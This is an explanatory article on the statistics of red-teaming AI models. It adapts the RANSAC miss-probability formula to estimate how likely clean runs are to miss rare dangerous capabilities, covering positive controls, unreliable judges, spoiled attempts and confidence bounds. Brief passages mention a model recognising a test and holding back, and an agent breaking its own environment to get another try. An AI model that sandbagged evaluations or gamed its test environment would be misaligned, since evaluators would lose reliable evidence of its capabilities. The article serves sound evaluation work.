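# The chance that k random red-team attempts miss a rare failure, and what a clean result says about a dangerous capability

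## The formula and where it comes from

Testers who try k times to make an AI model do something dangerous and see nothing still need to know how likely it is that they missed something. A short formula gives one answer. If an attempt works only when c conditions hold together, and a random draw meets each condition with probability W, then k independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − W^c)^k. The formula comes from computer vision. Two researchers at SRI International published the reasoning behind it in 1981 as a way to decide how long a program should keep guessing before giving up.

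### Red-teaming and capability evaluation

Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail, so that its makers find the failure first. The practice came to AI from security, and according to *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), governments and companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic have made it a key part of evaluating AI. A red team writes prompts, holds conversations or sets up tasks meant to draw harmful output from a model. Developers use both their own staff and outside specialists for this before a release, as *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) describes, and they summarise the findings in a system card, the public document that accompanies a new model. An attempt is one trial that testers score once, whether it is a single prompt, a whole conversation or a run by an AI agent. A hit is an attempt in which the model fails by showing the behaviour the testers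 are looking for. The judge is the person, program or other model that decides whether an attempt was a hit.

A dangerous-capability evaluation measures what a model is able to do, which can differ from what it will agree to do. Testers might ask it to break into a test server, or to troubleshoot laboratory work that could also serve a weapons programme. Elicitation is the use of prompts, tools, extra training and computing effort to bring out the model's best performance, and poor elicitation can hide a real ability. The result matters because many developers' safety frameworks commit them to particular safeguards once a model reaches a stated threshold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment guided by more than 100 experts, records that several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological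 weapons.

A single hit shows that a failure is possible but not how often it happens. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) distinguishes red-teaming from rare-event estimation on this basis. A clean run, meaning a set of attempts with no recorded hit, leaves open whether the failure is possible. Its weight as evidence depends on how often a hit would have turned up if the model could produce one.

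### Random sample consensus

Fischler and Bolles (1981), in *Random Sample Consensus*, wanted to fit geometric shapes to data that contained gross errors, such as a feature that a program had mistaken for part of an object. The usual method, least squares, uses all the data and relies on the good points to smooth out the bad ones, but one bad point can make it fail. Their example has seven points, six of them close to a straight line and one far off it. If you fit a line to all seven, discard the point that fits worst, and repeat until four points remain, the bad point is still among them.

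Their own method, RANSAC, randomly draws just enough points to determine a shape, two for a line or three for a circle. It computes that shape and counts how many of the remaining points lie close to it. If enough do, it keeps the shape and refines it using all the points that fit. Otherwise it draws again, up to a set limit. In a companion paper, *A RANSAC-Based Approach to Model Fitting*, Bolles and Fischler used the technique to find metal cylinders in distance measurements.

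The formula sets the limit on the number of draws, k. If the limit is too low, the program may never pick a set of good points, and if it is too high, the program wastes time. Fischler and Bolles wrote w for the probability that a randomly chosen point is good and n for the number of points in a draw. The letters W and c, also from object recognition, stand for the same two quantities. According to Schönberger, Larsson and Pollefeys (2025), in *Fixing the RANSAC Stopping Criterion*, the vast majority of RANSAC programs still rely on the 1981 calculation.

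### The derivation

Take the circle, so that c = 3. A draw is useful only if all three points belong to the circle. Each does with probability W, and if the points are independent, all three do with probability W × W × W. For any c, the probability that one draw succeeds is

p = W^c

and the probability that it fails is 1 − W^c. (Drawing points without putting them back makes p slightly smaller than this, which matters when there are few points.)

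The second step multiplies across draws. Two draws both fail with probability (1 − W^c) × (1 − W^c), provided that the first has no influence on the second. After k draws the probability that every one has failed is

Z = (1 − W^c)^k

This is the miss probability, which Fisher (2002), in *The RANSAC (Random Sample Consensus) Algorithm*, defines as the chance that the program stops "without finding a good fit if one exists". People can easily overlook the condition "if one exists" when they apply the formula in another field.

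Usually the person running the search picks an acceptable miss probability first and wants to know how many draws it takes. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

k = log Z / log(1 − W^c)

rounded up to a whole number. Suppose half the points are good and a draw needs three of them, so W = 0.5 and c = 3. One draw then succeeds with probability 0.125. Eight draws, the average wait for a success, still miss 34% of the time. To bring the miss probability below 1%, the formula gives log 0.01 / log 0.875 = 34.5, so the program needs 35 draws.

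Fischler and Bolles worked through the case of W = 0.5 with four points per draw instead of three. The success probability halves to 1/16, and they found that 90% assurance of at least one good draw takes 35.7 draws. Almost the same number of draws therefore leaves a miss probability of about 10% with four points, compared with under 1% with three. Cleaner data require far fewer draws. In the course notes *RANSAC Paradigm*, fitting a line with W = 0.8 takes only five draws for 99% assurance.

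A success takes 1/p draws on average, but that is too few to rely on. Fischler and Bolles showed that the standard deviation of the wait is nearly as large as the average (15.5 against 16 in their four-point case), and they suggested making two or three times the average number of draws. When p is small, 1/p draws produce no success about 37% of the time, and reducing that to 5% takes about 3/p draws.

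### From image points to red-team attempts

The same arithmetic applies to a red team once each symbol has a counterpart.

| Symbol | In RANSAC | In red-teaming |
|---|---|---|
| W | Probability that a random point is good | Success fraction: probability that a random draw meets one condition for a hit |
| c | Points in one draw | Number of conditions that must hold together |
| p = W^c | Probability that a draw contains only good points | Hit rate: probability that one attempt is a hit |
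| k | Number of draws | Number of attempts |
| Z | Probability that every draw contains a bad point | Miss probability: chance of no hit in k attempts although hits are possible |

Testers run an AI agent on a practice server, where a hit requires it to look at the right program, spot the flaw in it and write code that exploits the flaw. If the agent manages each of these half the time, independently, then c = 3 and W = 0.5, the hit rate is 0.125, and 35 runs bring the miss probability below 1%, as in the circle example. Real conditions will seldom be equally likely, but the testers can still multiply the separate probabilities to get p, and the miss probability is (1 − p)^k. If they cannot break a hit into conditions, they can work with p directly.

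A RANSAC program deliberately draws its points at random. In red-teaming, the randomness comes partly from which prompts the testers happen to try and partly from the model, which normally picks each word by a weighted draw and so can answer the same prompt differently each time. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) reports an experiment with 100 responses per configuration, with the prompt and settings held fixed. Every model tested produced some harmful responses, and these appeared at every setting of temperature, the parameter that controls how random the word choice is. Estimates from very few samples tended to be near zero. This is expected from the formula, since a prompt that produces a harmful answer 5% of the time will produce none in three tries 86% of the time.

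The value of k depends on what counts as one attempt, so testers have to state the unit. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives the example of an expert who sends a hundred prompts, adapting each one to the last reply. Kaur counts the whole campaign as one attempt, and a second would mean starting again with another operator or random seed. Entering k = 100 would make the clean run look like far stronger evidence than it is.

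If a rarer failure has a hit rate of 0.001, or one attempt in a thousand, then 1,000 attempts will miss it with probability 0.999^1000, or 37%. Kaur applies this arithmetic to published test sets and finds that it takes 2,995 attempts to get the miss probability below 5%. AdvBench, a widely cited set of 520 adversarial prompts, would miss such a failure 59% of the time even if every prompt were an independent draw. The largest set in Kaur's comparison, with 2,100 items, would miss it 12% of the time.

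| Hit rate p | Miss probability after 1,000 attempts | Attempts for a miss probability below 5% | Attempts for a miss probability below 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | under 0.01% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.001 | 37% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.0001 | 90% | 29,956 | 46,050 |
| 0.00001 | 99% | 299,572 | 460,515 |

Each tenfold drop in the hit rate requires about ten times as many attempts for the same chance of finding the failure. A thousand attempts are very likely to find a failure that happens once in a hundred tries, but very unlikely to find one that happens once in a hundred thousand.

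### What the formula assumes

These numbers hold if testers know p, the conditions within an attempt are independent, the attempts are independent of one another and share the same p, and the judge recognises every hit. RANSAC comes fairly close to meeting most of these assumptions, but red-teaming may not.

Someone has to supply p, or W and c, before the formula gives a number. Bolles and Fischler expected users to estimate the share of gross errors from what they knew about how the data were collected. In the seven-point example, the data suggest a value, since six good points out of seven is close to the 0.85 that Fischler and Bolles used. A red team has no such set of points to count. Kaur stresses that the hit rate depends on the elicitation procedure, the scoring rule, the threat model and the way testers sample, as well as on the model. A failure that one team would hit once in a thousand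 attempts might come up once in fifty for a team with better tools.

The formula uses W^c as the hit rate, which assumes that the conditions within an attempt are independent. Random drawing nearly guarantees this in RANSAC, but in a conversation, meeting one condition can make another less likely. A prompt that disguises a dangerous request well enough to get past a refusal may also disguise it so well that the model gives a vague or irrelevant answer. The true hit rate would then be lower than W^c, and the miss probability higher than the formula gives. If the conditions tend to hold together, the hit rate would be higher and the miss probability lower.

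The second multiplication assumes that attempts are independent. This is a reasonable starting point when testers send the same prompt many times under the same settings. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) uses the assumption this way to project failures from test results, and describes it as a first-order approximation that leaves out correlated, adaptive and adversarial behaviour. It therefore doesn't account for red-teamers who adapt their attempts as they learn.

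The judge can flag harmless replies as hits or miss real hits. *Agentic Security* (2026) describes an automated red-team harness that reported many successful jailbreaks, meaning prompts that get past a model's safeguards. On inspection, most were refusals that quoted the harmful phrase. Such false alarms make a clean run appear to contain hits, but testers can find them by reading the flagged replies. A missed hit, however, is recorded as a failed attempt. The paper puts the sensitivity of simple pattern-matching judges, the share of real hits they flag, at roughly 0.9. At that sensitivity, a hit rate of 0.001 becomes a recorded hit rate of 0.0009, and the number of attempts needed for a 5% miss probability rises from 2,995 to 3,328. A judge that caught only half the hits would require about twice as many attempts as a perfect judge.

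RANSAC has a similar problem. Even a draw of only good points can give a poor fit, because the points contain small measurement errors. *Accurate Motion Estimation through Random Sample Aggregated Consensus* (2017) therefore recommends typically running two or three times the calculated number of draws. Red-teamers can also run more attempts than the formula gives, but they have little reason to use the same multiplier, which is based on experience with images.

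Even when every assumption holds, the miss probability is only the chance of a clean run if the model has a given hit rate, as in Fisher's "if one exists". If a hundred models each have a hit rate of 0.001 and each gets 2,995 attempts, about five will have a clean run. A developer may instead want to know how likely a model is to have the capability after a clean run. That also depends on how plausible the capability was before the test, so a clean run doesn't imply a 5% chance that the model has the failure, or a 95% chance that it lacks the capability. The 5% also applies only to a hit rate of 0.001. A model with a hit rate of 0.0001 would have a 74% chance of getting through the same 2,995 attempts without a hit.

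## When the success fraction can be known

The formula (1 − p)^k needs a value for the hit rate p. The best source would be a proof that p can't fall below a certain number, but red-teamers have no such proof. A program may be able to estimate p from its own data, but a clean run contains no hits from which to estimate it. In practice, red-teamers therefore have to assume a value for p unless they can measure it on another model that has the capability.

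### A proven minimum

The Miller–Rabin test checks whether a large odd number n is prime. Gary Miller devised it in 1976, and Michael Rabin turned it into a randomised test in 1980. A program picks a random whole number a below n, called a base, and does a calculation that has only a few possible results if n is prime. Any other result proves that n is composite, meaning a product of smaller numbers.

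The program writes n − 1 as 2^s × d, where d is odd. It divides a^d by n and takes the remainder, then squares that remainder up to s − 1 times, keeping only the remainder after dividing by n each time. If n is prime, either the first remainder is 1 or one of the remainders is n − 1. This is because, when n is prime, a^(n−1) always leaves a remainder of 1, and the only remainders whose squares leave 1 are 1 and n − 1.

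If n = 91, which is 7 × 13, then n − 1 = 2 × 45, so for each base a the program only has to check the remainder when a^45 is divided by 91. For base 3 the remainder is 27, which proves that 91 is composite. For base 9 the remainder is 1, which a prime could also give, so base 9 does not prove that 91 is composite. Of the 90 possible bases, 18 fail to prove it.

For every odd composite number, at most a quarter of the bases fail. If an attempt is one random base and a hit is a proof that n is composite, p is at least 3/4, and k independent bases all miss with probability at most

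(1 − 3/4)^k = 4^−k

In the Miller–Rabin primality test, at most a quarter of the possible bases fail to expose an odd composite number, so the chance that ten random bases all fail is below one in a million. This bound holds without knowing the exact share of failing bases, which is often much smaller than a quarter. The older Solovay–Strassen test guarantees only that at least half the bases work, so it needs twenty to reach the same bound.

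The guarantee also covers a number chosen to fool the test, because the program picks the bases at random. A fixed list of bases doesn't give the same protection, since for any finite list, some composite number passes with every base on it. A prime passes with every base, so the test never gives a false alarm.

Nobody has proved anything similar for language models. A model that can help with a weapon might show that ability on one prompt in ten or one in ten million, and no theorem rules out the lower rate.

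### An estimate from the same data

RANSAC has no guaranteed minimum for W, because an image can contain any share of bad points, but it can estimate W as it runs. In the standard method, which Schönberger and colleagues describe, the program estimates W as the share of points that fit the best shape it has found so far, then recalculates how many draws it needs.

Suppose the program is searching for a circle, with three points per draw and a target of 99% assurance. If its best circle so far fits 20% of the points, it estimates p as 0.2^3 = 0.008 and sets the number of draws at 574. If a later draw produces a circle that fits half the points, the estimate rises to 0.125 and the number of draws needed falls to 35. If the program has already made that many, it stops.

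Underestimating W wastes time, but overestimating it makes the program stop too early. If the threshold for counting a point as close is too loose, 70% of the points may seem to fit when only half are good. The program will then stop after 11 draws, with a true miss probability of 23% instead of 1%. A wrong shape that happens to pass near many points can have the same effect. So can degenerate data, in which the good points are arranged so that several different shapes fit them. Some later variants of RANSAC are designed to handle degenerate data.

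Even the correct W gives too high a value for p when there are few points, because the program draws them without replacement. With 10 good points out of 20 and three per draw, the exact probability is 10/20 × 9/19 × 8/18 = 0.105, compared with the formula's 0.125. All 35 planned draws then miss 2.0% of the time. With 10 good points out of 50 and five per draw, the formula gives 14,389 draws, and all of them miss 18% of the time. Schönberger and colleagues tested the exact calculation on simulated ellipses with 100 points, a fifth of them good. With it, the program made 49% more draws and recovered 6.1% more of the ellipses.

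A red team that has had some hits can estimate p in a similar way. Three hits in 200 attempts suggest a rate of about 1.5%, which is enough to plan further testing. A clean run, however, has no hits to estimate from, so the value of p has to come from outside the run.

### What the hit rate depends on

A hit rate from another test may not apply, because p depends on both the model and the test procedure. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, define p through a threat model with three parts: what counts as success, which harmful requests the attacker makes, and the conditions the attacker works under.

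Sampling settings are one such condition. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 100 harmful prompts to two Llama 2 chat models under 49 settings, drawing 49 responses to each prompt under each setting. At all but the highest temperatures, the judge counted about 20% of responses as harmful. But the share of prompts with at least one such response in 49 rose with temperature, because more prompts went from almost no chance of success to a small one. A team that sends each prompt once would therefore disagree with a team that sends it 49 times about whether temperature matters.

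The number of responses sampled per prompt matters just as much. Chouldechova and colleagues sampled 50 responses from Llama 2 7B Chat for each of 160 prompts, at a high temperature. They counted a prompt as a success if any response was harmful, which gave a success rate of 83%. Other researchers had reported 31% for the same model and prompts with one response per prompt. The prompts themselves can also distort the rate. Ten of these prompts were meant to represent political activities that OpenAI's policy forbids, but Chouldechova and colleagues judged only one a clear violation.

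With AI agents, p also depends on the computer that runs the test. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports that scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, differed by 6 percentage points between the setups with the most and the least computing resources.

### Positive controls

A positive control is a reference model that has the capability and goes through the same test as the model in question. Its results show how often the test finds the capability when it is there. Kaur requires one for any clean run meant to count as evidence. Kaur observes that laboratories routinely build such models but that almost none publish the hit rate.

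Suppose testers want to know whether a new model can exploit a certain kind of software flaw. They take an older model that can, run their agent test on it 20 times and record 12 hits. They then run the same test five times on the new model and record none. The best single estimate of the control's hit rate is 12/20 = 0.6. If the new model had the capability and showed it equally often, five attempts would all miss with probability

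(1 − 0.6)^5 = 1.0%

Twenty attempts don't pin the rate down very well, though. A control with a lower true rate could also have given 12 hits through luck. The lower 95% confidence limit is the rate at which 12 or more hits in 20 would happen only 5% of the time. By the Clopper–Pearson method, which Kaur also uses, it is 0.394. At that rate the miss probability is

(1 − 0.394)^5 = 8.2%

The 8.2% is eight times the first figure, from the same data, and is more useful for a safety claim because overestimating p makes the clean run look stronger than it is. A two-sided 95% interval for p runs from 0.36 to 0.81, and its lower end gives a miss probability of 10.7%. A sixth clean attempt would bring the 8.2% just below 5%. A larger control would also help. With 120 hits in 200 attempts, the lower limit rises to about 0.54 and the miss probability for five attempts falls to about 2%.

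The confidence limit accounts only for chance in the control's 20 attempts. It applies to the new model only if that model, assuming it has the capability, would show it at least as often per attempt as the control did. This requires the same prompts, tools, time limits and scoring, and the same definition of an attempt. The control also mustn't be much more capable than the level the testers are worried about. If it exploits the flaw easily, its success rate is a poor guide to how often the testers would catch a model that can barely exploit it.

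The new model must also be as easy to elicit as the control. If safety training makes it refuse requests that the control accepts, its hit rate will be lower even when its ability is the same. If its hit rate is 0.3, half the control's estimated rate, five attempts miss 17% of the time, and at a quarter of the control's rate they miss 44% of the time. Kaur raises a related problem: a model that recognises a test may hold back, so a rate measured on the control would overstate what the procedure can find in that model. More attempts won't help if they all share the same blind spot on the new model. Kaur accepts that treating the control as a valid stand-in is an assumption. Kaur also asks how often the procedure gives a hit on an acceptable model, which matters for turning a clean run into odds.

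A control is still much better than no measurement. If the procedure rarely finds the capability in a model that has it, testers learn that a clean run would be weak evidence that the capability is absent, and they can improve the procedure before using it.

### Assumed hit rates

Without a control, testers have to assume a hit rate, p, and their assumption can determine how strong the evidence looks. Kaur calculates that the 520 AdvBench prompts would all miss the failure 0.5% of the time if p is one in 100, and 95% of the time if p is one in 10,000. A clean run therefore looks like strong evidence under the first assumption and almost none under the second.

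Testers may have some basis for the rate they assume, such as the hit rate of an earlier model. But the newer model's safety training may have made the failure rarer without removing it, in which case the old rate would be too high. Kaur takes rates from published estimates and calls them "defensible rather than authoritative". An assumed rate is safest in a conditional statement. For example, if at least 1% of random attempts would trigger the failure, a run of 300 would miss it at most 4.9% of the time.

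### Imperfect judges

If the judge recognises only a share d of hits, the recorded hit rate falls from p to dp, and the miss probability becomes

Z = (1 − dp)^k

If 1% of attempts succeed (p = 0.01) and a red team makes 300 random attempts (k = 300), the chance of missing the failure is 4.9% with a perfect judge and 9.0% with a judge that recognises 80% of successful attempts.

Measured values of d vary far more than this. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared four automated judges with human majority labels on 596 model responses. A classifier trained for the task, from the HarmBench safety benchmark, caught 97% of the harmful responses, while three general chat models prompted to act as judges caught between 6% and 65%. The false-alarm rates in the table below follow from Gao's published precision, recall and accuracy, and the last column applies the formula to 300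 attempts with p = 0.01.

| Judge | Share of hits caught (d) | Share of harmless responses flagged | Miss probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect judge | 100% | 0% | 4.9% |
| HarmBench classifier | 97.4% | 16% | 5.3% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 64.8% | 13% | 14% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17.4% | 1% | 59% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 5.9% | 1% | 84% |

With the weakest judge, a clean run of 300 attempts provides almost no useful evidence. All three chat models are small, and Gao didn't tune their prompts, so a larger model with tuned prompts may do much better. But the range is wide enough that testers can't safely assume a value for d.

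Whether a judge recognises a hit also depends on the kind of hit. Gao added a sentence of refusal to the start of harmful responses that the judges had correctly flagged. The chat models then reversed between 39% and 88% of their verdicts, while the classifier reversed 0.4%. A red team that used one of these chat models as its judge could easily miss harmful responses that open with a refusal.

False alarms accumulate as the run gets longer. If the judge wrongly flags a share f of harmless responses, and its errors are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm in k harmless responses is

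1 − (1 − f)^k

At f = 0.001, the chance of at least one false alarm is 26% for 300 attempts and 95% for 3,000. More attempts make both real hits and false alarms more likely. Chouldechova and colleagues give the overall rate of recorded hits, which in the notation used here is dp + f(1 − p). For a rare failure, the second term, the rate of false alarms, can be much larger than the first. With p = 0.001, d = 0.8 and f = 0.01, more than nine in ten recorded hits are false alarms.

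Schwinn and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, found this effect in published attack methods. One of them, Best-of-N, retries a prompt with small random changes, up to 10,000 times per request. In one comparison it looked like the most successful attack, but it came last once the researchers corrected for false alarms. They also collected 6,642 human labels and tested four automated judges on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses. The judges' average accuracy was close to the 50% expected from guessing. Combining judges didn't solve the problem, because they sometimes agreed on the wrong answer.

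These cases were unusually hard because people had labelled only responses that another automated judge had already flagged. The near-chance accuracy therefore doesn't apply to every response a red team collects, most of which may be plain refusals. The labels also can't show how many hits the first judge missed, because nobody labelled the responses it didn't flag.

Missed hits are harder to find than false alarms. In the example with p = 0.01, k = 300 and d = 0.8, the judge misses 0.6 hits on average in the whole run, so a random sample of unflagged responses will probably contain none. It is better to measure d on responses that people have already confirmed as hits, which a positive control can supply.

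If the same judge scored the control, its count of 12 hits in 20 attempts already leaves out the successes it missed. The resulting 0.6 therefore estimates dp, and multiplying it by d would correct for those misses twice. People still have to check the 12 hits for false alarms. If three are false, the estimate falls to 9/20 = 0.45, and the probability that five attempts all miss rises from 1.0% to 5.0%.

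This shortcut works only if the judge is equally good at recognising hits from both models. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two models with the same true hit rate, 50%, and a judge that is 80% accurate on each. The judge records 46% for one model and 60% for the other because its mix of missed hits and false hits differs between them.

### Spoiled attempts

An attempt can also fail because a tool breaks, the connection drops or the scoring program never runs. Counting such attempts as unsuccessful makes a model look less capable than it is on a capability benchmark, but safer than it is in a red-team test, because each broken attempt adds to k without giving the model a chance to show the rare failure.

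Infrastructure failures can spoil a large share of attempts. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026), a paper on Terminal-Bench, excluded about 27% of trials from one analysis because of them. If a 300-attempt run lost the same share, only 219 attempts would count. At a hit rate of 0.01, the miss probability would rise from 4.9% to 11%, or to 17% with a judge that catches 80% of hits.

Some of these faults look like normal results. In *Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents* (2026), the agent's vision service went offline. The agent correctly answered that its vision was down, and the test graded this as a failure. The researchers now treat any run with such a fault as inconclusive and repeat it. *MANGO Arena* (2026), a simulated supply chain in which AI agents place the orders, recorded failed calls to a model as orders of zero. It recommends counting cases where the agent "never decided"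 separately from its actual decisions. An empty response in a red-team log can likewise be mistaken for a refusal. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) describes a case where the grader hadn't run but the output looked normal.

Testers should leave an attempt out of k if something outside the model prevented a fair trial, then run a replacement and report how many attempts they replaced. Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026) follow a similar rule in *From Evidence to Action*. They leave infrastructure failures unscored and publish how many planned runs they completed. In one of their experiments, 194 of 1,980 runs had no score. They also don't treat the absence of an action as proof that the agent correctly refused.

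The decision to replace an attempt must not depend on its score. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), which tests whether agents can speed up software, selected runs based only on completion time and technical status. A red team that reran only its hits because it suspected an error could get a clean result from a model that fails regularly. If an agent breaks into a test server and the server then crashes, the hit still proves that the agent can break in, and testers should report it even if they exclude the attempt from their estimate of p.

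When an agent runs out of time, the attempt still counts because the time limit is part of the test, and the judge should score whatever the agent had done by then. In the Terminal-Bench analysis, 11.8% of timed-out trials passed. Recording every timeout as a failure would have missed those successes, which in a red-team test could be hits. A clean run with many timeouts supports a claim about that time limit only, since an attacker might let the agent work for longer. If a stalled connection caused the timeout, it is an infrastructure failure, and testers should repeat the attempt.

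The same distinction applies to damage to the test environment. *InfraBench* (2026), which tests agents on computer networks and servers, discards and repeats any attempt that fails during setup. Once the agent has started work, the attempt counts, even if the agent disables the network it was supposed to repair. Otherwise an agent could get another try by breaking its own environment.

Replacing spoiled attempts can still leave the estimate of p too low if hits and breakdowns tend to occur together. A successful cyberattack may take hundreds of steps, while a refusal takes one, so the attempts closest to a hit have the most opportunities to crash. The completed attempts would then contain too many refusals. Testers can check for this by comparing the lengths of spoiled and completed attempts. They can also mix runs of the positive control in with the others. If a control with a hit rate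 of 0.6 records five misses in a row, which would happen by chance only about 1% of the time, the test itself has probably broken.

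## What a clean run shows when the hit rate is unknown

Testers can still use a clean run to put an upper bound on the hit rate when they have no positive control and no good basis for assuming a rate. They choose a miss probability they are willing to accept, then find the hit rate at which a clean run would be that unlikely. If they accept a 5% miss probability, 300 clean attempts give an upper bound of about 1%.

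### The exact bound and the rule of three

Call the accepted miss probability α. Since (1 − p)^k falls as p rises, the bound is the value of p at which it equals α:

(1 − p)^k = α

p = 1 − α^(1/k)

If the hit rate were above the bound 1 − α^(1/k), a clean run of k attempts would have had a probability below α. For α = 0.05 and k = 300, the bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/300), or about 0.99%. Statisticians call this a 95% upper confidence bound, since 1 − α is 95%.

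Taking natural logarithms gives k × ln(1 − p) = ln α. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is close to −ln α / k. Since −ln 0.05 is 2.996, the 95% bound is about 3/k, known as the rule of three. The 99% bound is about 4.6/k. The rule of three is conservative because it always gives a slightly higher figure than the exact formula.

| Clean attempts k | Exact 95% bound | Rule of three | Exact 99% bound |
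|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% | 14.2% |
| 300 | 0.99% | 1% | 1.5% |
| 3,000 | 0.100% | 0.1% | 0.15% |
| 30,000 | 0.010% | 0.01% | 0.015% |

Hanley and Lippman-Hand explained the rule to doctors in a 1983 paper, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) return to one of its examples in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*. A contrast agent used in X-ray imaging causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients. A new agent has caused none in its first 167 patients, which gives an upper bound of 1.8%, or 12 times the old agent's known risk. If the new agent were as risky as the old one, there would be a 78% chance of seeing no reactions in 167 patients. The clean record therefore gives little reason to think the new agent is safer. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) made the same point to surgeons in *Probability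 of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, when some were reporting no deaths or complications from keyhole operations.

The bound is a special case of the Clopper–Pearson method, which also gave the lower limit for the positive control. The method's upper limit is the hit rate at which the observed number of hits, or fewer, would occur with probability α. With no hits, that rate is the p that solves (1 − p)^k = α. One hit in 300 attempts would raise the 95% bound from 0.99% to 1.6%.

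Statistical software often reports a two-sided 95% interval, which allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end. But a hit rate can't be below zero, so after a clean run only the upper end can be wrong. GraphPad's *The meaning of "95% confidence" when the numerator is zero* explains that the result is a 97.5% bound. This bound is about 3.7/k, or 1.2% for 300 attempts. Two teams with identical clean runs could publish different "95%" figures, so they should state whether they used a one-sided or two-sided interval.

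### What 95% confidence means

The 95% means that if testers calculate bounds this way for many runs, including runs with hits, at least 95% of the bounds will be at or above the true hit rate. Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, explain that the probability applies to the bound, which varies from run to run, while the hit rate is fixed but unknown. A clean run of 300 attempts therefore doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that the hit rate is below 1%.

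Suppose a laboratory tests many models, all with a hit rate of 1.5%, and gives each 300 attempts. About 1.1% of the runs will be clean, and each of those will give an upper bound of 0.99%, which is too low. The method is still as reliable as claimed, because every run with at least one hit gives a bound above 1.5%. But if the laboratory publishes only its clean runs, every bound it publishes will be too low.

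The bound is not an estimate of the hit rate. After 300 clean attempts, it is 0.99% whether the model's hit rate is zero or 0.1%. The true bound can be higher if the attempts resemble one another, as prompts built from one template do, because similar attempts provide less information than the same number of independent ones.

### Adding a prior

To give a probability for the hit rate itself, testers need a prior, which is a description of how plausible each value of p was before the test. Bayesian statistics combines the prior with the results to give a posterior, the corresponding description after the test. A uniform prior treats every hit rate from 0 to 1 as equally plausible. Multiplying it by the probability of a clean run, and rescaling so that the total is 1, gives the posterior density

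(k + 1)(1 − p)^k

Its mean is 1/(k + 2), which is also the probability that the next attempt will be a hit. After 300 clean attempts this is 0.33%, about a third of the 95% bound.

The posterior probability that the hit rate is above some value x is (1 − x)^(k+1). So 5% of the posterior lies above 1 − 0.05^(1/(k+1)), which is the exact 95% confidence bound for k + 1 clean attempts. Littlewood and Wright found this difference of one in a test of software that shuts down a nuclear reactor. To show with 99% confidence that the software fails less than once in 1,000 demands, the standard method requires 4,603 demands without a failure. With a uniform prior, the number is 4,602.

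Someone who had a uniform prior could therefore read the confidence bound as a probability about the hit rate. But a uniform prior gives a 50% chance that the model fails in more than half of all attempts, which few people would believe about a model that normally refuses harmful requests.

Other priors can give very different answers. Winkler and colleagues use the beta family, in which a prior with parameters a and b counts roughly as having already seen a hits in a + b attempts. After k clean attempts the posterior mean is

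a / (a + b + k)

The uniform prior has a = b = 1. The Jeffreys prior, another common choice for someone who claims to know nothing, has a = b = 0.5. After 300 clean attempts, the Jeffreys prior gives a mean of 0.17% and a 95% limit of 0.64%, compared with 0.33% and 0.99% for the uniform prior. As a and b both approach zero, the 95% limit also approaches zero, although the test results haven't changed. With no hits, the numerator of the mean comes entirely from the prior. If there had been 20 hits, it would be 20.5 or 21, and the choice between the two priors would hardly matter.

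Winkler and colleagues recommend using a prior based on real information. For the contrast agent, they suppose that the new agent is expected to be about as risky as the old one, with a 95% chance that its risk is below 0.75%. After 167 patients without a reaction, the 95% limit is 0.11%, compared with 1.8% from the rule of three. That prior draws on experience with the old agent, but a developer could get an equally low figure from a prior based mainly on confidence in its own safety training, so readers need to see the prior as well as the result. *Estimating the probability of failure when testing reveals no failures* (Miller, Morell and colleagues, 1992) gives formulas for software that include prior assumptions about failure and allow for some inputs being more common than others.

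A high estimate can be the less cautious one. *The First Positive* (Smith, Winkler and Fryback, 2000) discusses a newborn screening test for rare disorders that had given about 13,000 correct negatives before its first positive, for the daughter of one of the authors. With the rule of three's upper bound as the false-positive rate, the chance that she had the disorder was only 1.7%. Winkler and colleagues instead used the posterior mean from an informed prior and got 5.3%. Red-teamers face the same problem when a judge that has never raised a false alarm flags its first reply. Using the upper bound on its false-alarm rate makes a real hit easier to dismiss.

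### The looser Hoeffding bound

Some proposals for certifying AI systems use a different bound. In Levy and Perl (2026), *Bounding the Black Box*, a regulator sets an acceptable failure probability and the developer shows by sampling that the system stays below it. The final step uses Hoeffding's inequality, which applies to the average of any independent scores between 0 and 1. The probability that the true average exceeds the observed one by t or more is at most exp(−2kt²). Setting this equal to α gives

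t = √(ln(1/α) / 2k)

If hits score 1 and all other attempts score 0, a clean run has an average of zero, so Hoeffding's upper bound on the hit rate is t. For 300 clean attempts at 95% confidence, t is 7.1%, compared with 1.0% from the exact formula. Hoeffding's bound shrinks only with the square root of k, so cutting it to a tenth takes 100 times as many attempts, compared with about 10 times as many for the exact bound. At 30,000 clean attempts, Hoeffding's bound is 0.71%, about 70 times the exact bound.

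Hoeffding's inequality is loose here because it covers every possible set of scores, including an even mix of zeros and ones, where chance variation is greatest. Results vary much less when hits are rare. Levy and Perl acknowledge that Hoeffding bounds are "notoriously conservative" and could lead developers to abandon models that are safe enough. For their example of a one-in-a-billion failure probability at 99% confidence, the exact formula requires 4.6 billion clean attempts and Hoeffding's requires 2.3 billion billion.

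The looser bound suits their method, which averages a robustness score for each input. These scores can fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the exact formula works only for yes-or-no results. A red team that records only whether each attempt was a hit can use the exact formula instead.

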